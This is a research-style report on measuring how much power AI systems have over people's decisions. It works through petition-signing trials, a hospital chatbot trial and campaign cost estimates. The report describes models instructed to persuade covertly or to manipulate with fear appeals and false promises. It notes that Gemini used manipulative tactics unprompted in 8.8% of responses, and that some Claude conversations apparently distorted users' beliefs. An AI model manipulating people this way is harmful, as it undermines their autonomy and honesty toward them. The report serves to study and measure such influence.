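|---|---|---|
| Moved toward signing | 10% | 40% |
| Moved away from signing | 0% | 30% |
| Signs regardless | 30% | 0% |
| Never signs | 60% | 30% |

A larger trial would make researchers more certain of the 40% and the 30%, but it wouldn't narrow this range, because both columns fit those figures exactly.

An average effect of zero can be even less informative. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) considers a website test in which each of two versions gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The change between versions may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every non-clicker into a clicker and every clicker into a non-clicker. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect can't be called harmless.

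The range is narrower when nearly everyone, or hardly anyone, would respond without the treatment. *Personal perils*, by the statistician Stephen Senn (2018), discusses EXPO, a trial in which 92.1% of patients healed on one stomach-acid drug and 87.3% on another. Between 4.8% and 12.7% of patients would therefore have healed only on the first drug. If the true figure is 12.7%, another 7.9% would have healed only on the second, and doctors could in principle heal everyone by giving each patient the right drug.

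The same reasoning applies to a campaign that can choose whom its chatbot talks to. If the chatbot moves 40% of people toward signing and 30% away, a campaign that could tell the two groups apart would have it talk only to the 40%. The 30% it would move away would sign if left alone, so 70% would sign in total, and the campaign's power over the signing rate would be 0.40 instead of 0.10. Few campaigns could sort people that well, but a small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect from using the same chatbot more selectively.

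### Strong influence over a few people or weak influence over many

Dahl defined M for a single respondent, but a trial's 0.10 is an average over many participants. A chatbot could produce this average with an M of 1 over a tenth of the participants, who sign if and only if it talks to them, and an M of 0 over everyone else. It could also produce it with an M of 0.10 over every participant, raising each person's chance of signing from 30% to 40%.

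A trial that observes each person once can't show whether influence is concentrated in some people or spread across all of them. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 patients who each try a new treatment once, with 700 successes. The treatment may work every time for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it may work 70% of the time for all of them. Senn complains that medical researchers often assume the first explanation without evidence.

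If influence is diffuse, the four types describe what people would do on one occasion and may not describe any lasting trait. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of signing with the chatbot and a 60% chance without it, and the two outcomes are independent. On a given day, 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of people would count as moved toward signing and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% as moved away, even though the chatbot makes everyone more likely to sign. A person in the moved-away group may not have disliked the chatbot's arguments.

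Over ten similar petitions, concentrated influence would lead the same tenth of people to sign ten extra petitions each, while diffuse influence would lead everyone to sign about one extra. The total number of added signatures would be about the same, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about domination, because only concentrated influence leaves some people's choices entirely dependent on the chatbot.

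Records of who used a system can partly show how concentrated its effect was. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. But only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on the others, the reduction among users was 4.6 / 0.17, or about 27 points.

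The average of 4.6 points therefore combines a large effect on a sixth of patients with no effect on the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report both kinds of figure. The 27-point figure is also an average, so the chatbot may have determined the outcome for about a quarter of its users, or it may have made a prescription somewhat less likely for all of them.

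The effect also varied by physician. Chen, Li and colleagues found it mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, and hardly at all among those who emphasized strict authority. The chatbot influenced the prescription through the patient, so a physician who ignored what the patient had learned could block that influence.

The average effects in Noy and Zhang's experiment on writing with ChatGPT didn't establish that everyone benefited. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (2026) reanalyzed the data and looked for the largest group, defined by participants' grades on an earlier task, that might have gained nothing. For writing quality, this group consisted of people who already wrote well and could include up to 25.6% of participants, at 95% confidence. The true share who gained nothing may be much smaller.

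### Effects that cancel

The Wisconsin risk assessment hardly changed how often the judge required cash bail overall, because it moved decisions in opposite directions in different cases. Imai and colleagues also looked for opposite effects by sex. By their counts, the judge gave signature bonds to 79.1% of women without the assessment and 83.8% with it, while the rate for men fell from 73.6% to 71.8%. They call this evidence only suggestive. By a rough calculation, the two changes differ by 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence for opposite effects by recommendation is more convincing because the decisions shifted in the direction of the advice.

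Effects on different responses can cancel out too. In the Chinese hospital, the chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot lowered prescribing and raised the share of visits that included a test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Spending on medicines fell, spending on tests rose modestly, and total spending didn't change. Measuring only total spending would have missed the chatbot's influence on care.

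On a platform with many automated accounts, the average effect may include bots as well as people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which success stories raised human users' engagement by 0.505 and lowered AI bots' engagement by 0.418. The average effect over all accounts was 0.043. A real platform might not behave this way, but opposite effects on people and bots would still partly cancel in the average.

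### The persuasion rate

An average effect of 0.10 is more impressive if only 20% of people were left to persuade than if 90% were. Economists often adjust for this with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News and Republican voting. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define it as the share of people who would act after a message among those who would not act without it. If the message moves nobody away, this equals

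(p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

In the petition example, the persuasion rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. The earlier figures for Wisconsin and Utah, where recommendations changed about 23% and about 10% of the decisions they could have changed, were also persuasion rates.

The formula assumes that the message moves nobody away from signing. Without that assumption, between 10% and 40% of all participants may have moved toward signing, so the persuasion rate lies between 14% (0.10 / 0.70) and 57% (0.40 / 0.70). The formula still gives a valid minimum. Tian and Pearl point out that it matches what the psychologist Cheng calls "causal power", the effect a cause would have if all other causes were suppressed.

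When someone has signed after talking with the chatbot, we can also estimate the probability that they would not have signed without it. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. In the petition example it is at least (p1 − p0) / p1 = 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. It could be as high as 100%, since it's possible that nobody would sign both with and without the chatbot. Courts have often used a doubling of the rate as a test of responsibility, because a doubling makes this minimum 50%. By that test the chatbot would not be responsible for any particular signature, although it may well have caused most of them.

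A message sometimes moves people away from the view it supports. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, compared newspaper articles from just before and just after the ruling. By their preferred method, the share with anti-vaccine content rose from about 18% to 30%, which looks like a backlash. They report a persuasion rate toward anti-vaccine content of at least 14%. This is a minimum because the ruling may also have moved some articles the other way. A simpler method gave a minimum of 6%, which could be due to chance.

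Researchers can make another mistake when only some people use the AI they are offered. Suppose a fifth of people use a chatbot, and the offer raises signing from 50% to 62%. The chatbot's effect on users is 0.12 / 0.2, or 60 percentage points. Dividing this by the 50% of the whole group who wouldn't have signed anyway gives a persuasion rate of 120%. This happens because the users were less likely than average to sign without the chatbot. The right denominator is the share of users who wouldn't have signed without it. Jun and Lee show that a common approximation in earlier studies can exceed 100% for this reason.

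The hospital trial has the same problem. Dividing the 27-point effect by the 87% prescription rate suggests that the chatbot prevented about 31% of its users' prescriptions. But the users were younger than other patients and more often on a first visit, so they might have received fewer prescriptions even without it.

### Narrowing the range

Assuming that the AI moves nobody away from the response reduces the range to a single number, which is 10% in the petition example. How plausible this is depends on the response. In Wisconsin, the assumption fails for "requires cash bail", because the assessment pushed the judge in both directions, but it is more reasonable for "does what the assessment recommends". Assumptions of this kind can also be useful without random assignment. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, used them to show that televised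 debates between presidential candidates have at most modest persuasive effects.

Data from people who choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot offer a partial check on the assumption that it never dissuades anyone from signing. If the assumption is right, the share of these people who sign must lie between 30% and 40%. A share of 25% would show that it is wrong, provided these people resemble the trial's participants.

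Such data can also narrow the range without the assumption. Suppose that under free choice, 15% of people use the chatbot and don't sign, while 5% sign without using it. The moved-away group must fall within these 20%, because its members would sign without the chatbot but not with it. The moved-toward group is always 10 percentage points larger, so its maximum falls from 40% to 30%.

Splitting participants into subgroups can tighten both limits. Suppose half the participants often sign petitions, and the chatbot raises their signing rate from 60% to 70%. For the other half, the rate rises from 0% to 10%. Among frequent signers, between 10% and 40% moved toward signing. Among the others, exactly 10% did, since none of them would have signed without the chatbot. The overall share is therefore between 10% and 25%. In Wisconsin, the overall cash bail rates of 25.2% and 25.6% imply only that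 the assessment changed at least 0.4% of decisions. Splitting the cases by recommendation raises that minimum to about 5%, before allowing for sampling error.

Researchers should choose the subgroups before they see the results. Senn describes a heart-drug trial in which 21 centers had lower death rates on the drug and 10 had higher ones. Some researchers concluded that the drug might harm certain kinds of patients. Senn and Harrell reanalyzed the data and found no more variation between centers than chance would produce. Chance alone would have led to higher death rates on the drug in about ten centers.

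Measuring the same people repeatedly can distinguish concentrated from diffuse influence. Suppose each participant considers 20 similar petitions and discusses a random ten of them with the chatbot. If the chatbot's influence is concentrated, a tenth of participants will sign all ten petitions they discuss with it and none of the other ten. If its influence is diffuse, participants will sign about four of the ten they discuss and three of the ten they don't, with some variation due to chance. This design comes closest to Dahl's definition because it estimates M for each person, although ten petitions in each condition give only a rough estimate.

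A single comparison per person is not enough to show who responded to a treatment. Senn calculates that an asthma drug could improve every patient's breathing by 250 ml and still appear to fall short of a 200 ml target in 36% of them, just because measurements vary from day to day.

Repetition also requires the effect of one treatment to wear off before the next observation. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalized medicine, questions whether this happens with psychological therapies, and it seems just as doubtful for persuasion, because people can't choose to forget an argument. Using a different issue each time reduces the problem, but then researchers learn how persuadable a person is in general, not how much power the chatbot has over one particular decision.

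Search results suit repeated measurement better, because one page of results probably has little effect on the next search. Participants in the browser-extension experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues averaged more than 500 clicks each. Data like these could show whether a few people always click the top result or most people sometimes do.

Randomizing the direction of the advice can reveal influence that a comparison with no advice misses. In the earlier example of random job recommendations, suppose 75% of people follow the advice whichever job it favors. Half of all participants then choose job A. If half would also have chosen A without advice, the average effect on choosing A is zero, and the chatbot may have changed nobody's choice or everybody's. Comparing the two recommendations gives much tighter limits. Since 75% of people choose A when the chatbot recommends A and 25% choose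 A when it recommends B, between 50% and 75% would take whichever job it recommended.

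## Judging scope: which responses, people and means a result covers

An estimate of M covers one response, from the people in the trial, after one kind of contact with an AI system. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether one chatbot has more power than another, or whether a chatbot that gets people to sign a petition could also change how they vote.

Dahl ran into this problem when he tried to rank people by power. He wrote that nobody would treat getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education as equivalent to getting 49 senators to support it. The number of people and the change in probability might be the same, but in 1957 the 49 senators were a majority of the Senate. Comparing scopes can be just as hard. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while a neighbor can get his own son to serve him breakfast in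 bed. Dahl controls two responses and the neighbor only one, but it's far from obvious that Dahl has more power.

He concluded that M ranks two actors correctly only if the actors, their means, their respondents and the responses are all comparable. He also argued that there is no general test of comparability, so researchers have to decide what to treat as comparable based on what they want to find out.

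Dahl thought a well-known study of a large Southern city had neglected scope. Its author asked local leaders to choose, from a list of forty people, ten to decide on a project that needed broad acceptance. He inferred from their answers that a small group at the top ran the city. But he didn't ask separately about taxes, schools and new industry, and different people might have led on each. In Dahl's own Senate rankings, Senator Magnuson was near the top on foreign policy and near the bottom on taxes, while Senator Millikin was second on taxes and in the lowest group on foreign policy. Those rankings have the chameleon problem, but a single ranking by "influence" would have hidden these differences between issues.

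Dahl's four terms also make a useful checklist for reading a trial:

| Term | What to check |
|---|---|
| Actor | Which model the researchers used, and who chose its instructions |
| Means | What the AI did, for how long, and whether people could easily avoid it |
| Respondents | Who took part, who dropped out, and what they already believed |
| Responses | What people did or said, what it cost them, and when researchers measured it |

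If two trials differ in the responses, people or means they cover, a reader needs some reason to think the difference doesn't matter before comparing them. For responses, the best evidence comes from trials that measured both what people thought and what they did.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Software randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. About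 a fifth discussed a neutral topic instead, such as recycling or fluoride.

Afterward, participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind it, and clicking a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (an average M of 0.128) and 19.7 in the second (0.197). Between the two, the researchers changed most of the models, nearly all of the instructions and two of the eight petitions. The figures therefore differ in actor, means and response, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

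The paper's main text gives these increases but not the share of the control group who signed, which readers need to calculate the persuasion rate. If 20% had signed after the neutral chat, a rise of 19.7 points would imply a persuasion rate of at least 25%. If 60% had signed, the rate would be at least 49%.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also asked people how strongly they supported the petition, on a seven-point scale, before and after the conversation. The AI increased both support and signatures, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

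The first experiment paired each of five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction, for 15 conditions. The researchers estimated each condition's effect on support and on signing. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

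Giving people facts about the issue also affected attitudes and signing differently. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, facts worked best on attitudes and worst on signing, which they raised by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points.

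One explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who had. A further check suggested that this wasn't just because supporters' ratings had little room to rise.

Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people, half of whom already support a petition. The first moves every non-supporter from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, which raises average support by a full point, but 4 is the neutral midpoint and none of them signs. The second changes nobody's opinion but gets 200 supporters to sign. The first chatbot would score far higher on a test of attitude change, even though its M for signing is 0 and the second's is 0.20.

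A developer or regulator who ranks AI systems only by attitude change could therefore overlook a system that is good at getting sympathetic people to act. In a close election, getting supporters to vote can matter as much as changing people's minds.

### How far 15 conditions can support a claim of no correlation

The paper claims in a heading that the effects on attitudes and behavior "are uncorrelated", but the data can't establish that. A correlation across 15 conditions depends on only 15 pairs of numbers, however many thousands of people took part. By the standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. In the experiment with eight conditions, the interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two experiments still gives an interval from about −0.37 to 0.51. The true relationship could be moderately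 positive, in which case attitude change would be a poor but usable guide to action.

Random error also pulls a correlation toward zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could easily be off by 4 or 5 points. If chance accounted for half the variation in each set of effects, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.3. The eight strategies in the second experiment differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation to correlate with any other effect.

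However, the same conditions were enough to reveal a strong relationship between how much participants said they had learned from the conversation and the effect on their support. Across conditions, the average learning rating had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. Its correlations with the effect on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. So if the effect on support had predicted the effect on signing nearly as well as learning predicted the effect on support, the researchers would probably have noticed.

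The correlations also compare one persuasive AI with another, so they don't show whether a persuader that is much better than another at changing attitudes would also be better at changing actions. This was true in the contest with professional canvassers described earlier, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat the canvassers both at changing attitudes and at raising donations. But that is only one comparison, and two unrelated rankings of two persuaders would agree half the time by chance. The AI also had different instructions for the two tasks, and facts about what a donation achieves may move people to act more than facts about an issue do.

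Attitude change is most safely treated as weak evidence of power over action. It can show that an AI affects people, but a study of whether one system gets more people to act than another should measure the action.

### What the action costs

Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. The first petition experiment also measured three other actions, all of which involved raising money for the organization behind the petition:

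| Response | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| Signs the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Leaves the money raised with the organization instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Donates from own bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +4.9% of the bonus |
| Clicks a screen up to 100 times to raise more money | +2.3 clicks |

These results can be compared as averages of M. A rise of 2.3 clicks out of 100 means that M averages 0.023 over making at least one click, at least two clicks and so on, as with a rating scale. A rise of 4.9% of the bonus means that M averages 0.049 over all possible sizes of gift. The AI apparently had much less power over the actions that required money or effort. The effect on clicking also depended partly on the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it.

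This comparison is only suggestive, because the actions differ in more than how demanding they are. But it gives no reason to think that an M of 0.128 for signing would also hold for something as demanding as volunteering for a campaign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe the behaviors as relatively undemanding and call for research on higher-stakes ones, such as vaccination.

### One model, three topics

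Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how results vary by topic in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky invented investment fund, or a choice between two invented food supplements.

About a third of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro after the researchers had told it to push them toward one side using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. Another third talked with the same model given a hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. The rest read cards that argued for one side. Everyone could then act on their choice, first by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and then by committing part of a small bonus.

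| Topic | Strengthened their initial view | Switched sides | Signed or asked for an adviser | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More with AI | More with AI | More with AI | No clear difference |
| Finance | More with AI | More with AI | No clear difference | More with AI |
| Health | Fewer with AI that had only a goal | More with AI told to manipulate | No clear difference | No clear difference |

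The same model influenced what people did with their money when the topic was investment, but had no detectable influence when the topic was public policy. One reason may be that people in the finance task could stake a bonus they might double, whereas those in the policy task were asked to give it away. An AI system, like the senators Dahl studied, can rank high in influence on one subject and low on another.

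The control cards also argued for a side, so the results measure what the AI added to a written case. Because the cards were unusually effective on health, Gemini may have influenced people's health choices as much as their other choices, even if it did little better than the cards. Participants also found the model less engaging and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training, so the topic may have changed the means of influence as well as people's response to it.

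### Paid attention

The petition experiments paid participants about £12 an hour, so nearly everyone assigned to a conversation had one. A campaign can usually only offer a conversation, which is a different means and could have a much lower M. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it is unclear to what extent people would voluntarily hold such long, information-dense conversations. In the Chinese hospital trial, only 17% of patients offered a chatbot used it, even though it could help with their own medical appointment.

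The people who accept may also differ from those who decline. People willing to chat about a petition against factory farming are probably more sympathetic to the cause than average. The petition experiments suggest that such people are the easiest to persuade to sign, so each voluntary conversation might produce more signatures than a paid one. But it would change minds less, because the people with the most room to change would be the least likely to start talking.

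### Who took part

The petition experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to live in the UK, speak fluent English and pass an attention check. Few dropped out after being assigned to a group (4.0% in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second), so the comparison between groups is probably sound for these participants. The effect may differ for people who never sign up for surveys.

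The range of petitions was limited too. All ten in the two experiments came from charities and campaign groups with causes such as protecting trees, reducing inequality and letting asylum seekers work. The effect was fairly consistent across them, but the results don't show how well an AI could gather signatures for, say, lower immigration.

Akbulut and colleagues report large differences between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, for example, participants in India were more likely to commit money or take another step, even though fewer of them had strengthened their initial view.

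These comparisons don't show that the AI had more power in one country than in another, because they combine people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards. Suppose 40% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards and 45% after talking with the AI, compared with 20% and 25% of Britons. Indians sign far more often, but the AI adds 5 percentage points in both countries. To compare its power, researchers would need to estimate its effect in each country and test whether the effects differ. The results do show that people in different countries responded differently to similar tasks, which is a good reason not to assume that a British estimate applies in India.

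Paid samples may also contain too few of the people an AI can influence most. In the study of ordinary conversations discussed below, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. People in that state seem unlikely to answer surveys about policy, and researchers would have good ethical reasons not to try to manipulate them.

### Models told to persuade and models in ordinary use

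The persuasion figures so far come from models that researchers told to persuade, so they don't show how often a model would try to persuade people in ordinary use.

Akbulut and colleagues partly investigated this. In the policy conversations, another language model checked Gemini's responses for eight manipulative tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. So the model used some manipulative tactics without being told to. But the hidden goal still gave it a side to argue for, which an ordinary assistant usually doesn't have, so 8.8% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

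The count of tactics is also a poor substitute for M. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views on the policy or signed, even though one version used the tactics more than three times as often. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to succeed, while attacks on other groups were associated with more success. But the study did not randomize individual tactics, so the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

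*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on ordinary use. The team, led from Anthropic, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the company's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave a person with false beliefs, or with value judgments or actions out of line with that person's own values.

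Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

In these conversations, users often asked Claude to judge whether a partner was manipulative, or to write the exact words of a message, and then apparently used what it wrote. Unlike the AI in a persuasion trial, Claude had no assigned position to defend. A test in which an AI argues for a policy researchers picked may reveal little about its influence over a breakup, because both the means and the response differ. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people asked GPT-4o for personal advice, is a closer match.

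Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in some conversations. In about one conversation in 2,100, a person appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,600, a person appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

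The rates aren't values of M, because there was no control condition. Someone who sends a hurtful message drafted by Claude might have written an equally hurtful one alone, in which case M for sending a hurtful message would be zero. Sharma and colleagues also count an action only if it conflicts with the person's values, which M doesn't require.

Still, the study identifies situations worth testing in a trial. Researchers could randomly assign people who want help with a difficult message to a chatbot that writes the whole text or to one that first asks what they want to say. They could then compare what people send and whether they still stand by it a month later. This would estimate how an ordinary chatbot feature affects decisions that people already bring to chatbots. Combined with a count of how often people make such requests, this estimate would give a much better idea of a chatbot's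 everyday influence than either figure alone.

### Questions and options that a trial fixes in advance

Researchers also set the topics and options before a trial starts. Akbulut and colleagues chose which policy each participant would think about and offered exactly two funds or two supplements. In the petition experiments, participants could sign or decline one particular petition, but they couldn't choose another problem that they thought deserved more attention.

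Political scientists raised a similar objection to Dahl's approach. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. A study of how a city council votes would miss the influence of a company that had kept pollution off the agenda. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that one party can have power over another by shaping what the other wants.

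Both points apply to AI systems. An assistant that summarizes the news helps determine which issues people think about, and one that suggests where to live determines which towns are on the list. AI systems may also shape people's preferences before a trial starts, and the trial takes those preferences as given. If a year of using a chatbot had made many people more sympathetic to animal welfare, that sympathy would be equally common in the treatment and control groups, so the estimated effect would not include it.

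But researchers could randomize some of these things too. Dahl's formula works for an omission if researchers can compare it with a mention. Suppose a chatbot describes three job offers to one group but leaves out the third for another group, whose members could still find it themselves. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second take the third job, then M for taking that job, with the omission as the means, is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. A trial that only compared arguments for the first two jobs would not have measured this effect.

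Feed experiments already do something similar. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching on X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and so what they would read later. Researchers could also ask participants which problems matter most to them and treat their answers as the response.

This reply seems right about agendas, at least for omissions that researchers think to test, but it is less convincing about preferences. Researchers could randomize access to a chatbot for several years and measure how people's values changed. But many people in the control group would use another chatbot, or live and work with people who did, and it would be hard to find anyone whose preferences had formed without influence from AI.

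## Adding up: from one encounter to a population

A trial usually estimates the average effect of one encounter with an AI system on one participant. The effect on an election or a market also depends on how many people have such encounters. Dahl had already found it hard to compare power over different groups of people. He wrote that as a teacher he could, with a probability close to one, get each of ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He asked who had more power, and thought the question had no answer unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

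Dahl had nearly complete control over a few people, while the police had partial control over a larger group. The responses also differed, since one was attending an exam and the other was moving a car. Dahl found no valid way to combine scope, number of people and change in probability into a single scale. He accepted only that when two actors are equal in two of these, the one with more of the third has more power.

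The problem is easier when everyone faces the same decision, such as a vote on a ballot measure. Multiplying the number of people by their average M then gives the expected number of changed decisions. This count is not a full measure of power, because strong influence over a few people and weak influence over many can give the same count.

### Reach, uptake, effect and persistence

For an AI system that people are free to ignore, the count is

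changed decisions = reach × uptake × effect × persistence

Reach is the number of people who get the chance to use the system, and uptake is the share who use it. Effect is the average M among those users right after the encounter. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains when they make the decision.

Suppose a campaign invites 1,000,000 voters to discuss a ballot measure with its chatbot. If 2% accept, the conversation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, and 15% of that effect remains on polling day, the campaign gains

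1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 300 votes

A reader who saw only the 10-point effect might have expected 100,000 votes. The 15% is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found when they questioned people again 5 to 10 months later. The campaign would gain 2,000 votes if all the conversations took place the evening before the vote and none of the effect faded.

Errors multiply as well. If each of the four factors could be half or double its assumed value, the total could be anywhere from about 19 to 4,800 votes.

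The effect also has to be measured among the people who would use the system. Suppose half the voters accept the invitation 4% of the time but never change their minds, while the other half would shift by 20 points if they used the system but never accept. Average uptake is 2% and the average effect is 10 points, as before, but the campaign gains no votes. A trial that pays everyone to take part would still measure a 10-point effect.

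Tappin argues in a 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that research has concentrated too much on how persuasive a message is per person and too little on how many people see it. The numbers in this report support him. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was about three times as persuasive as random laypeople. Uptake can vary far more, from under 1% for an advertisement to nearly 100% in a paid study. A company that built a mediocre persuader into an app people already open every day could easily change more decisions than a campaign whose excellent persuader few people visit.

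### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the cost of getting people's attention. The researchers first ran survey experiments. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later.

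They then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. They assumed that a campaign would show the video as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. People watch an advertisement less attentively than a video in a paid study, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 percentage points. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

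For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it and assumed it would keep its full 5-point effect.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an ad on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
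| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumptions about the advertisement. If 14% of the advertisement's effect survived, which is the experts' median estimate, the effect would be 0.7 points and the cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, the cost would be between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived. Assuming the worst about advertisements is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid underestimating the relative threat from AI, but it's a poor way to find out which method is cheaper.

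Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. They also found that people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage with the chatbot, than people who came through Meta. If the chatbot kept only 14% of its effect, the cheapest route would cost about $340 per persuaded voter. The term "persuaded voter" overstates the result, because the 5 points are a change in support for a policy, and someone can change their mind about tuition without changing their vote.

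The chatbot was also harder to scale up. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 people if it reached all of them. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, an uptake of 0.9%. At that rate, showing the advertisement to a million people would persuade about 440 voters, compared with 500 for a million viewers of the YouTube advertisement. Low uptake offset the chatbot's larger assumed effect on each person, which was 100 times that of the YouTube advertisement.

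Later evidence changes several of these inputs. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points instead of 13. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third. But if the vote were many months away and persuasion faded as much as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the original $48 to $74 would rise to roughly $125 to $195. The effect of advertisements would fade too, so the rate of fading alone doesn't determine which is cheaper.

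Campaigns may also find better ways to start conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run these chatbots don't need to pay for anyone's attention. The $48 to $74 estimate is for a campaign that starts with no audience, so it is a poor guide to what influence would cost such a company.

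### When people influence one another

Multiplying the four factors assumes that the AI affects only the people who talk to it. An experiment on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections shows how wrong this can be. On election day, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had already clicked a button saying they had voted. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues checked voting records and estimated in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012) that the message directly brought about 60,000 more people to the polls, and that another 280,000 voted because a friend had seen it.

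Comparing users who saw the message with a control group that saw nothing would have missed most of this. About 98% of users saw the version with pictures, so nearly everyone in the control group had friends who saw it. Those friends influenced both groups, so subtracting one group's turnout from the other's cancels their influence. The researchers detected this influence by comparing the friends of people who saw the message with the friends of people in the control group. The message displayed friends' faces, so the effect of a private chat with an AI might spread much less.

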